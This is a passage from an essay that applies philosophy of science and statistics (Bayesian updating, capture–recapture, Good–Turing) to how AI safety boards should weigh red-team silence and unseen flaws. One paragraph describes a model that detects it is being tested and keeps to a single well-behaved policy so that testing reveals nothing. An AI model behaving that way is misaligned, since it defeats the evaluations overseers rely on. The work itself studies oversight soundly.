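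3. The view that we should not believe our scientific theories is itself a philosophical theory.
4. So we should not believe that view.

Fabio Sterpetti answered on Stanford's behalf that the argument about philosophy is the one that defeats itself, because it is a philosophical theory and implies that we should not believe philosophical theories. Mizrahi replied that this is no problem for him, since he derives it from Stanford's argument only to show that Stanford's argument has absurd consequences.

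Sterpetti also tried to restate Stanford's argument so that it doesn't rely on a weak induction. In his version, scientists have routinely failed to conceive of later theories, and we have no reason to think their abilities have changed. We therefore have reason to believe that a theory has unconceived alternatives unless we can prove that it has none, which is impossible. Mizrahi objected that this just moves the doubts from the inference to the premises. The argument also sets far too high a standard, because we can be justified in believing that a theory has no serious rivals without proving it.

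Mizrahi's argument is a problem for anyone confident that we shouldn't believe scientific theories. It is less useful to someone who wants to go on believing them, because losing confidence in a pessimistic argument doesn't provide a reason for optimism. It is also little help to a developer, because a board can check past reviews to see whether reviewers of new AI models often miss serious flaws, without first settling whether philosophers should believe their theories.

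### Rowbottom's challenge

Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* does not rely on the induction. How strongly a test result supports a claim depends partly on how likely the result would have been if the claim were false. That probability depends on every alternative to the claim, including those nobody has thought of, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon called the problem of estimating it "utterly intractable".

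Suppose a board is 50% confident that a model's safeguards will hold. It then learns that every attack in a test failed. This result was certain if the safeguards are sound, and the board estimates that it had a 10% chance if they are not, based on the ways of failing it has thought of. The board's confidence therefore rises to about 91%. Then someone thinks of another way the safeguards could fail, one that the test would probably have missed. If this raises the 10% estimate to 50%, the board's confidence drops to 67%, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

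Rowbottom asks people who trust a theory why they are confident that no such alternative would change their estimates, but he doesn't claim that any exist. He and Kitcher therefore disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof. In a safety review the developer has that burden, so Rowbottom's challenge is harder to dismiss there than in physics.

He also extends the challenge from unconceived theories to unconceived observations, models, experiments and other things. He imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find ancient murals all over Iberia that they take to show ducks. They have never heard of rabbits, which died out there long ago. When someone digs up rabbit remains, a young archaeologist realises that the murals may show rabbits instead. The discovery changes what the murals are evidence of, even though the murals themselves are the same. Similarly, a red team might file a batch of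 odd requests under "failed attacks" until somebody recognises them as the early stages of an attack that works.

A board may also be unaware of an objection because nobody has thought of the test that would reveal it. Doctors, for example, could have run blind trials, in which patients don't know which treatment they are getting, centuries before the first recorded one in the late eighteenth century.

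No developer can show that nobody will ever think of a better test, so this challenge counts against every safety case.

### Evidence you know you don't have

Nathan Ballantyne's *Counterfactual philosophers* (2014) considers people who would have become philosophers if things had gone slightly differently, but who died young or went into law, for example. Some of them would have found good objections to views we hold. If hearing those objections would have changed our minds, it seems too convenient to keep our views only because an accident prevented us from hearing them.

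These people would presumably have thought of new defences too, and it is hard to say whether we would have ended up more or less confident. In a safety review, though, the developer has normally put its best arguments in the safety case already, so a reviewer it didn't hire is more likely to add an objection than a major new argument for the system's safety.

Other evidence exists but hasn't reached us. Milburn, in *Unpossessed evidence*, gives the example of Pat, who has been reading the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. Whenever she thinks of an objection, she soon finds an answer. Then she hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked behaviourism and convinced some psychologists and linguists. She doesn't know what his criticisms are, but her belief in behaviourism now seems less reasonable.

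Pat's new evidence is that some competent people found Chomsky convincing. This is an undercutting defeater because it suggests that what she has read may poorly represent the available evidence. Milburn quotes Ballantyne's definition of a fair sample of evidence, which requires a selection process that makes every possible sample of a given size equally probable. Pat's sample was not fair, because Skinner chose most of it.

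By this definition, hardly anyone has a fair sample of the evidence about anything, since teachers, libraries and habit all affect what we read. It is more useful to ask who selected the evidence and what they wanted. A board whose evidence comes entirely from the developer is in much the same position as Pat, and should ask for the test results the developer left out.

### Evidence you should have had

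Pat knows that there are criticisms she hasn't read, whereas in Harman's example you didn't know about the letters saying that Donald was in San Francisco. Some epistemologists have cited such examples to show that evidence you don't have can make your belief unjustified. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman would have disagreed, because he thought the letters could stop you *knowing* that Donald was in Italy while leaving you justified in believing it.

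Goldberg has also done much to develop the idea of normative defeat, which is that evidence can count against someone's belief if she *should* have had it, even if she didn't. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that its maker withdrew last month, and the letter announcing the withdrawal is unread on her desk. Her patients are entitled to expect her to read such letters. If normative defeat exists, she isn't justified in believing the drug is safe, even though nothing she is aware of suggests otherwise.

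Some philosophers deny this, including Nikolaj Nottelmann in *Against Normative Defeat* (2021). A critic can agree that the doctor deserves blame for ignoring her post, but argue that this is separate from how well her evidence supports her belief. Suppose a colleague reads all his post, but his copy of the letter was lost. The two doctors have the same evidence about the drug, so it seems odd to say that only his belief is justified.

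A board doesn't have to settle this. Even if its members' beliefs are justified in the critic's sense, the relativised survival rule's scrutiny condition doesn't let them accept a safety case after ignoring a report they should have read. The scrutiny condition also differs from normative defeat, which depends on what the unread report contains. Suppose two boards each leave a red team's report unread, and one report describes a serious flaw while the other describes none. Normative defeat applies only to the board with the adverse report, because only that board has missed evidence against its belief. Both boards violate the scrutiny condition, which seems right because neither knew what its report contained.

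The critics have a stronger point about evidence that is hard to find. If a board "should have had" all the evidence that might have changed its mind, it would be at fault after every accident. A reasonable standard would probably require a board to know about a report in its own files and to get a radiologist's opinion of a system that reads X-rays, but not to find an obscure doctoral thesis.

### General pessimism and specific signs

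Stanford's induction and Rowbottom's challenge give general reasons for pessimism. They apply to every claim of a certain kind, so a board can't use them to show that one safety case is better than another. Ballantyne's and Goldberg's work is more helpful when it points the board to a particular gap, such as a report it hasn't read or an expert it hasn't consulted.

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a way to separate the two kinds of ground. He asks how often theories of some type really have no equally well-supported rival, given that nobody has found one. The answer depends on two frequencies. He calls one *plausibility* (*p*), the share of all theories of that type that have no such rival. The other is *sensitivity* (*s*), the share of theories *with* a rival for which somebody has already found one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a theory has no rival when nobody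 has found one is

1 / (1 + (1 − *s*) × (1/*p* − 1)).

If *p* is only 0.2 but *s* is 0.9, the chance is about 71%, so a good search can make up for a low *p*.

The formula also works if we replace rivals with cogent objections. General pessimism then corresponds to a low value of *p*, which is the same for every safety case of a given type, and specific signs are evidence about *s*. For each of two imaginary safety cases, the table gives the chance that no cogent objection exists, given that nobody has found one.

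| Safety case | If *p* = 0.2 | If *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Well searched (*s* = 0.9) | 71% | 53% |
| Poorly searched (*s* = 0.5) | 33% | 18% |

Becoming more pessimistic lowers both chances but leaves their order unchanged. It could still affect the decision, because a board might accept a safety case at 71% confidence and refuse it at 53%. (For a dangerous system it would presumably want far more than either.)

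General pessimism also does harm if people take it too far. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* warns that science might stop working properly if scientists felt obliged not to believe their best theories, partly because it is unclear which theories Stanford's argument covers. Similarly, a board that refused every safety case because of unknown objections would give developers no reason to search for those objections.

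Dellsén doesn't think anyone can calculate *s* for real theories, but he lists four things that affect it: how hard the subject is to think about, how willing people are to consider alternatives, how many skilled people are working on it, and how long they have had. A board can look for similar signs.

Suppose that the three teams that reviewed the developer's safety case all specialise in writing clever prompts. The top claim is about serious misuse over six months, which could include fraud, but nobody who investigates fraud has seen the case. This is a specific sign of unstated objections, since a fraud investigator would probably know of methods that the three teams have never encountered. The board still can't name an objection, but it can ask fraud investigators to look for one. If two of them then spend a fortnight on the case and find nothing new, the board has little reason left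 to expect unstated objections about fraud.

A new class of system is another reason to expect unstated objections. If the developer's earlier models only answered questions and this one can also send emails and make payments, long experience with the earlier models is less useful to the board than it seems. Reviewers may keep looking for harmful answers when the danger now lies in harmless-looking actions. Because nobody has much experience with such systems, consulting one more expert is less likely to help, and a small trial might do more.

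If the teams raised most of their serious objections in the last week of a two-month review, they probably hadn't found them all by the end. But they may have received access to the full model only that week, in which case the timing would reflect the developer's delays more than the number of objections left to find. The board should ask when the teams raised each objection and when they received access.

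Even without any of these signs, the board has a general reason to worry about the six-month claim, because attackers will keep inventing methods. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero argue in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* that the strength of Stanford's argument depends on the status of the alternatives scientists failed to conceive. A similar distinction applies here, because a more diverse review can find objections that the three teams overlooked, but it can't find an attack that depends on a technique nobody will develop until August.

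The board can at least estimate how often that happens. Suppose that in each of the last four half-years somebody published a new technique that got past the safeguards of most models then in use. This record wouldn't show that the developer's model is worse than its competitors. Four half-years is also a small sample, but unlike Stanford's, it leaves out no successes. The record would give the board a good reason to refuse a claim covering six months and ask the developer for one covering six weeks.

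## What silence from reviewers shows, in numbers

A claim that covers only six weeks gives attackers less time to invent new attacks, but the board still has to decide how much it can infer about the current model from the three teams' silence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the teams found no serious flaws, rather than finding some that the developer then fixed.

Let *p* be the probability that the board gave to a serious flaw before anyone had looked, and let *d* be each team's detection probability. Assume that the teams miss flaws independently, that they report whatever they find, and that they never report a serious flaw in a system that has none. If there is a flaw, the chance that all *n* teams miss it is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If there isn't, they are certain to find nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a flaw after *n* silent reviews is

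*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 have a serious flaw and 800 don't. One team misses the flaw in 100 of the 200, a second team misses it in 50 of those, and a third in 25. That leaves 825 systems in which nobody found anything, and 25 of them, or about 3%, have a flaw. (Dellsén's formula for theories without rivals gives the same answer if we take the sensitivity of the whole search to be 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.)

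Silence from three teams can therefore reduce the risk from 20% to 3%, even if each team has only a 50% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. This result depends heavily on both *p* and the chance of detection. If *p* were 0.5, three silent reviews would leave a risk of 11%. The risk would also be 11% if *p* were 0.2 but each team had only a 20% chance of finding the flaw.

A team's chance of finding a flaw, *d*, depends on the kind of flaw, the time the team has and its access to the model. Mayo's severity requirement is roughly that *d* be high for the particular flaw. In estimating *d*, the board should count only flaws the team would report to it. If a team would find half of all serious flaws but report only four in five of those, *d* is 0.4, and the 3% becomes 5%.

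### Objections to sound systems

Reviewers sometimes object to systems that have nothing seriously wrong with them. Kaur (2026) allows for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by using two rates. If a test elicits harm with probability *q*₁ from a model whose risk is too high and *q*₀ from a model whose risk is acceptable, *n* clean results multiply the odds of excessive risk by [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. When *q*₀ is zero, this is the same factor as before.

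If a red team gets past bad safeguards 90% of the time and good ones 10% of the time, to use illustrative rates, one clean result divides the odds that the safeguards are bad by nine. If it gets past good safeguards 85% of the time instead, five clean results divide those odds by less than eight, because a red team that beats good safeguards almost as often as bad ones fails mostly by luck. Kaur concludes that a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative.

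Silence is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the board thinks a model gives harmful answers to either one prompt in 100 or one in 200, and starts with 20% confidence in the higher rate. If the model gives no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, that confidence should fall to about 2%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers it from 20% to only 16%.

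### When three teams count as one

The most important assumption is that the teams miss flaws independently. Suppose instead that they trained together and use the same tools, so that any flaw one team misses, the others miss too. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then 0.5 rather than 0.125. If none of them reports a flaw, the chance that there is one is about 11%, the same as if only one team had looked.

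Most real teams are probably somewhere in between. We can split the prior of 0.2 into a 0.15 chance of a flaw these teams could find and a 0.05 chance of one they could not, such as a method of fraud that would never occur to specialists in writing clever prompts. (We can add these chances because we assume the system has at most one serious flaw.) Each team still has a 50% chance of finding a flaw of the first kind. Of 1,000 systems, 150 have a flaw the teams could find, 50 have one they could not, and 800 are sound. All three teams find nothing in about 19 of the 150, all of the 50 and all of the 800, so a system that passes all three reviews has about a 7.9% chance of a flaw.

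| Silent reviews | Independent teams | All blind spots shared | Some flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 11% | 5.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11% | 5.9% |

The last column can't fall below 50 out of 850, because more reviews of the same kind can only reduce the 150. After ten reviews, almost none of the 150 are left.

Part of the difference between 3.0% and 7.9% is because the split also lowers each team's overall chance of finding a flaw, from 50% to 37.5%. If we raise their chance of finding the findable flaws to two-thirds, the overall chance is 50% again, but three silent reviews still leave a 6.5% chance of a serious flaw. So even an accurate estimate of the average share of serious flaws a team finds can mislead the board if every team misses the same ones.

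Different reviewers can lower the floor because they have some chance of finding the other 50. Suppose a fraud investigator has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that the three teams would never see, and no chance of finding any of the flaws they look for. If she reviews the system after them and also finds nothing, the risk drops from 7.9% to 5.2%, and the floor drops from 5.9% to 3.0%. A fourth team of prompt writers that found nothing would lower the risk only to 6.9%. The investigator would lower it by about as much as that team even if her chance were only 20%.

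A reviewer's silence adds evidence for a safety case only if she had some chance of finding a flaw that the other reviewers would miss. A poet would have a different outlook from three teams of prompt writers, but that alone wouldn't give her such a chance.

The shared blind spot may come from the testing conditions rather than from the reviewers. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and follows a single policy throughout the tests. Everything the testers see then depends on that policy, so no amount of testing can reveal more about the model than the policy does. A prompt writer and a fraud investigator with nothing in common could still be misled by the same good behaviour.

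### Knight and Leveson: programs that failed together

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence for this is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In multi-version or "N-version" programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Advocates of the method had assumed that the versions fail independently, so that two would very rarely fail on the same input.

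Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified anti-missile system. An earlier experiment with the same specification had exposed its ambiguities. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the same tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

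Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 if failures were independent. That excess is about 100 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Copying isn't a likely explanation either, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. Some of the faults were natural mistakes. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point or zero at an end point. More than one student checked for zero and forgot about 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults occurred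 in two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had championed N-version programming, objected, as did some of his former students. They argued that the task was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual, so the experiment hadn't tested N-version programming as they practised it. In their own study, programmers wrote six versions in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

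Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the number of identical faults was irrelevant. A vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and in their experiment quite different faults had often caused that. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used methods close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion they had.

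Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger case, since their critics had no measurements that showed independence. But people sometimes overstate what they claimed. They warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not say that N-version programming was useless. It helped a good deal in their own experiment, where a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average and a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on only about one. Someone using the usual calculation, which assumes independence, would therefore have correctly concluded that three programs were safer than one, but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40.

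Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak for us to take it as an axiom.

### From programmers to reviewers

Finding someone else's mistake is a different task from avoiding your own, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about reviewers. But it suggests a reason why reviewers would also fail together, which is that some parts of a problem are harder for nearly everyone. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They thought this made sense, because if programmers are likely to make certain errors, so are the people who write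 the tests.

The simple formula understates the risk when some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the reviewers have never met. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy, and each team has a 90% chance of finding them, while the other half are hard, and each team has a 10% chance. Each team still finds 50% of flaws on average. But all three teams will miss an easy flaw once in 1,000 times and a hard one 729 times in 1,000. Overall they miss about 36.5% of flaws rather than 12.5%, so if they report nothing, the remaining risk is 8.4% rather than 3%. The teams are independent for any particular flaw, but the board doesn't know whether a flaw would be easy or hard. If there is a flaw, the first team's silence makes it more likely to be a hard one, which the other teams would probably miss too.

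The tenfold excess of joint failures does not carry over to reviewers. If three teams each miss half of all flaws, all three would miss 12.5% of the flaws if their misses were independent, and at most 50% if they were not, which is only four times as many. Large multiples are possible only when each program or team rarely fails, as was the case for the programs.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with writing many versions of a program, now that language models have made this cheap. Models make reviews cheap too, so a developer could have one model review its safety case 100 times overnight. Every copy would have the same training, so if that training made the model overlook a flaw, all 100 reviews would probably miss it. I would be surprised if they were as useful as reviews by three people from different professions,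 but we would need to measure what each group finds to know.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

A board can measure *d* by hiding flaws in the system or the safety case before the review and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds five of ten planted flaws, the obvious estimate is 0.5. The board can also use the planted flaws to estimate how many real ones there are. If the same team finds seven real flaws, and we assume it found half of those too, there were about 14.

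Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of *d*. If reviewers find five of them, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.19 to 0.81. With a prior of 0.2 and three independent teams, the risk that remains if no team raises an objection could be anywhere from about 12% to 0.2%.

The method also assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Harlan Mills introduced it to software testing. According to Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, John Musa and his co-authors objected that planted defects are much easier to find because naturally occurring ones are hard to imitate. If they are right, the measured *d* is too high, and the board will be too reassured.

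Nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, so this method can't measure the 0.05 in the split prior. The record of past systems might provide a rough figure. If outsiders later found serious flaws of a kind the reviewers had never considered in two of 40 comparable systems, 0.05 would be a reasonable starting estimate, though probably too low, because other such flaws may not have been found yet.

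### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same method works without planted flaws if two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second team found six of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Its 10 findings are then about half of the total, so there are about 20. In general, the estimate is

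*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two teams found and *m* is the number they both found. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen. With only five shared findings the estimate would be 24 in all, with seven unseen, and with seven shared findings it would be about 17, with two unseen. Whether two reports describe the same flaw is often a matter of judgment, so a single disagreement about that can change the estimate substantially.

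The formula assumes that:

- the set of flaws stays the same between the two searches
- each team has the same chance of finding every flaw
- one team's finding a flaw doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it.

Retraining the model between the reviews violates the first of these assumptions. Differences in how hard the flaws are to find violate the assumption of equal chances, and they make the estimate too low. Both teams find the easy flaws, and the large overlap makes it seem that they have found nearly everything. Suppose there are ten easy flaws that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 11 flaws and they share about eight, so the formula gives a total of about 15, half the true number.

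Teams that compare notes also overlap too much. But if one team looks only for fraud and the other only for dangerous chemistry, they may hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. The board wants reviewers with different blind spots, but the more their specialisms differ, the less it can learn from their overlap.

Software engineers have tried the method on documents with a known number of defects. Briand and colleagues used inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents included requirements for a cash machine, which had 29 defects, and a parking garage, which had 27. These defects were made while writing the documents, not planted. The versions of the method they tested tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

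With at least four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommended a "jackknife" estimate, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of different defects found plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found, where *k* is the number of inspectors. For the two teams above, each counted as one inspector, this gives 16 + ½ × 10 = 21. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most evaluations recommended a jackknife model of this kind, but that experience of using such estimates in practice was still needed.

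Attempts to correct the underestimates have had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved their estimates by sorting the defects into groups and applying a factor based on experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) tried adjusting each estimate by the size of the errors in earlier inspections, but found theoretical limitations in this method, which the data confirmed. In an earlier study that Briand and colleagues describe, researchers who didn't know the true number of defects asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is a weak test, because an inspector's sense of how many defects remain depends on the same search that missed them.

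When the reviewers have similar skills, a board could therefore treat a capture–recapture estimate as a likely minimum. It would have good reason to keep looking if the estimate were four unseen flaws, and little reason to stop even if the estimate were zero.

### Good–Turing

Suppose the developer invites outsiders to test the model, and they send in 40 reports of harmful answers. Many describe the same few weaknesses, but six each describe a weakness that appears in no other report. The chance that the next report will describe a new weakness is then 6/40, or 15%, according to the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

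Six of the 40 reports describe a weakness that no other report describes. Only these six would have been new if they had come last. If the next report comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it is new should therefore be about 6 in 40.

The 15% is an estimate of how often new weaknesses will turn up, not how many there are. It could come from one weakness that the testers missed or from 1,000 rare ones. The estimate also assumes that reports are independent draws from a stable source. If the testers read each other's reports and try the same tricks, there will be fewer unique reports and the estimate will be too low. Someone who wants to misuse the model also has a reason to avoid every method the developer already knows about, so their next attempt is much more likely to be new than a tester's next report.

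Forty reports are also too few for much precision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate's error that holds whatever the source is like. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*),

where *N* is the number of reports. For 40 reports and 95% confidence, this comes to about 83 percentage points, which is no help at all. Getting it down to five points would take more than 10,000 reports. The actual error will usually be much smaller than the guarantee allows, but the board shouldn't treat 15% as more than a rough guide.

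The estimate also depends on how people group the reports. If two of the six unique reports describe the same weakness in different words, only four are unique and the estimate falls to 10%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to language models' output, counts some paraphrases separately and therefore treats its figures as upper bounds on novelty. Grouping different weaknesses together lowers the estimate, so a developer who wants a low figure can get one by using broad categories such as "jailbreak".

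### Estimates for AI models

Developers usually look at test results as they come in. If they recalculate the Good–Turing estimate after every batch and stop testing as soon as it is low enough, they will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks the results.

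Their method resembles a gambler betting that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a threshold, say 10%. In a simplified version, she starts with £1. Every session without a new kind of failure multiplies her money by 1.05, and every session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, her money stays the same on average, and if it is higher, she tends to lose. As long as the chance is at least 10%, the probability that she ever reaches £20 is therefore at most 5%. If she does reach £20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. Getting there takes 62 sessions in a row without a new failure, and each new failure wipes out the gains from about 12 sessions. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points, so that early losses, when almost every failure is new, don't ruin her for good.

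They tried this on records of people using AI coding agents. A language model identified failures in the sessions, and the researchers grouped these into 538 kinds. They drew sessions at random from the records, so they knew the true chance of a new kind of failure at each point. That chance started at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. In 97.3% of trials, their bound stayed above the true chance across all 3,000 sessions, against a target of 95%, and it was tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing. On average, the developer would have had to check 3,045 sessions before the bound fell below 10%. Letting a cheaper, less reliable judge do most of the checking cut the number of full checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

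Passing a 10% threshold still means that up to one session in ten could fail in a way nobody has seen, which would be alarming if the failures were serious. The guarantee also applies only if the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the developer knows and can correct for. This condition is more plausible for ordinary coding tasks than for attacks.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will meet situations that occurred fewer than some minimum number of times in its data, rather than only those that never occurred. This seems sensible for safety reviews too, since a team that tried a kind of attack once and failed has hardly ruled it out.

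These estimates leave out how bad a failure would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Kaur calculates where a fixed set of prompts stops being useful. Even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response can't halve the odds that a model's rate of harmful responses is r rather than r/2, if r is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, a board would learn more from a test that dangerous models usually fail and safe ones usually pass than from a longer list of prompts.

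## When to stop looking and decide

The board can always commission another test, but even a well-designed one takes time and money, and people go without any benefits of the model while it runs. To decide when to stop, the board has to weigh the time, money and lost benefits against the harm from mistakes that another test might prevent. It can't determine how much those mistakes matter from evidence about the model.

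### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have this problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work, whether or not they notice. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone there had thought of the problem that way.

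"Inductive risk" is philosophers' term for the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas, who wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought this showed instead that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine turns out to contain no active virus. That might be enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will therefore let down either the doctor or the vet. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to both doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability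 that the batch is safe, which the doctor and the vet can each combine with how bad each kind of mistake would be for their own patients.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and so has decided that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

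Whoever is right about scientists, a release board has to act, as a doctor does. It can't release a model to degree 0.92, just as, in Jeffrey's example, a skater who tries the ice can't arrange to fall in only partway. Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the red team would report probabilities and the board would judge how bad each possible outcome would be. This is still attractive for safety reviews, because it stops the red team from quietly deciding how much risk the public should bear.

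The division can't be complete, because reviewers make many small decisions before they have any probability to report, such as whether one alarming answer in 400 is a finding or a fluke. They will reasonably be quicker to write up an answer about nerve gas than one about parking fines. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, whose job is much like that of a red team reporting to a board.

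### What one more review is worth

After three reviews by similar teams raised no objections, the developer's model still had a 7.9% chance of a serious flaw, allowing for flaws that none of the teams could see. Suppose a flaw would do 1,000 units of harm, and refusing the model would only forgo its benefit. The expected harm from releasing it is 0.079 × 1,000, or 79 units. Jeffrey's criterion is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the higher total. By that criterion, the board should release the model if its benefit is above about 79 units.

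Suppose the benefit is comfortably above 79, and someone proposes a fourth team of the same kind. About 2.2 percentage points of the 7.9% come from flaws such a team could find. It would find half of those, so it has about a 1.1% chance of finding a flaw. If it does, the developer can repair the flaw for 50 units instead of causing 1,000 units of harm, which saves 950. The review is therefore worth at most about 0.011 × 950, or roughly 10 units, since the team might not report what it finds or the repair might not work.

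The review is worth even less to a board that would otherwise refuse the model. If the benefit is only 60, the board would still refuse after a fourth review that raised no new objection, because the risk would only fall to 6.9%. If the benefit is between about 69 and 79, such a review could lead the board to release the model, but the gain is still under 10 units.

For a board that would release the model anyway, the first team's review was worth about 71 units, the second 39 and the third 20. A fifth would be worth 5. Hiring another team of prompt writers could therefore soon cost more than it is worth, even though the chance of a flaw is still around 6%. The board would then have good reason to stop hiring such teams, but stopping wouldn't make the model safe enough to release.

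The fraud investigator is a better choice. If there is a flaw that the three teams would never see, she has a 50% chance of finding it, so her overall chance of finding such a flaw is about 2.9%.

| Next review | Chance of finding a flaw | Worth if a flaw costs 1,000 | Worth if a flaw costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth team of prompt writers | 1.1% | 10 | 107 |
| Fraud investigator | 2.9% | 27 | 286 |

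If a flaw would cost 10,000 units, release needs a benefit above about 790, and even the fourth team may be worth hiring.

Delay can reverse these answers. Suppose each review costs 4 units and takes two weeks, and a flaw costs 1,000. If each week of delay costs 2 units, the total cost of a review is 8 and both are worthwhile. At 8 units a week, the total is 20 and only the investigator is worth waiting for. At 15 units a week, the total is 34 and neither is. A developer therefore has a motive to exaggerate the cost of delay, and the board should ask who would bear it. A week of lost revenue and a week in which patients go undiagnosed may both matter, but there is no reason to count them equally.

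Setting the harm at 1,000 involves the ethical judgment Rudner described. A company that counted only its own fines and lost customers might put the harm at 200, and would then release the model for a benefit of 16.

Some people would object to averaging at all when the harm is severe. For cases where we have no basis for probabilities, Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A board following this rule would refuse any release with a benefit below 1,000 units, even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million. Jeffrey thought the rule absurdly pessimistic as a general policy, since it treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. He granted that it is sometimes wise to be as cautious as possible, and that he had no account of when. Wald's assumption is less strange here than in Jeffrey's examples, because someone trying to misuse a model really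 is an opponent, but attackers still can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist.

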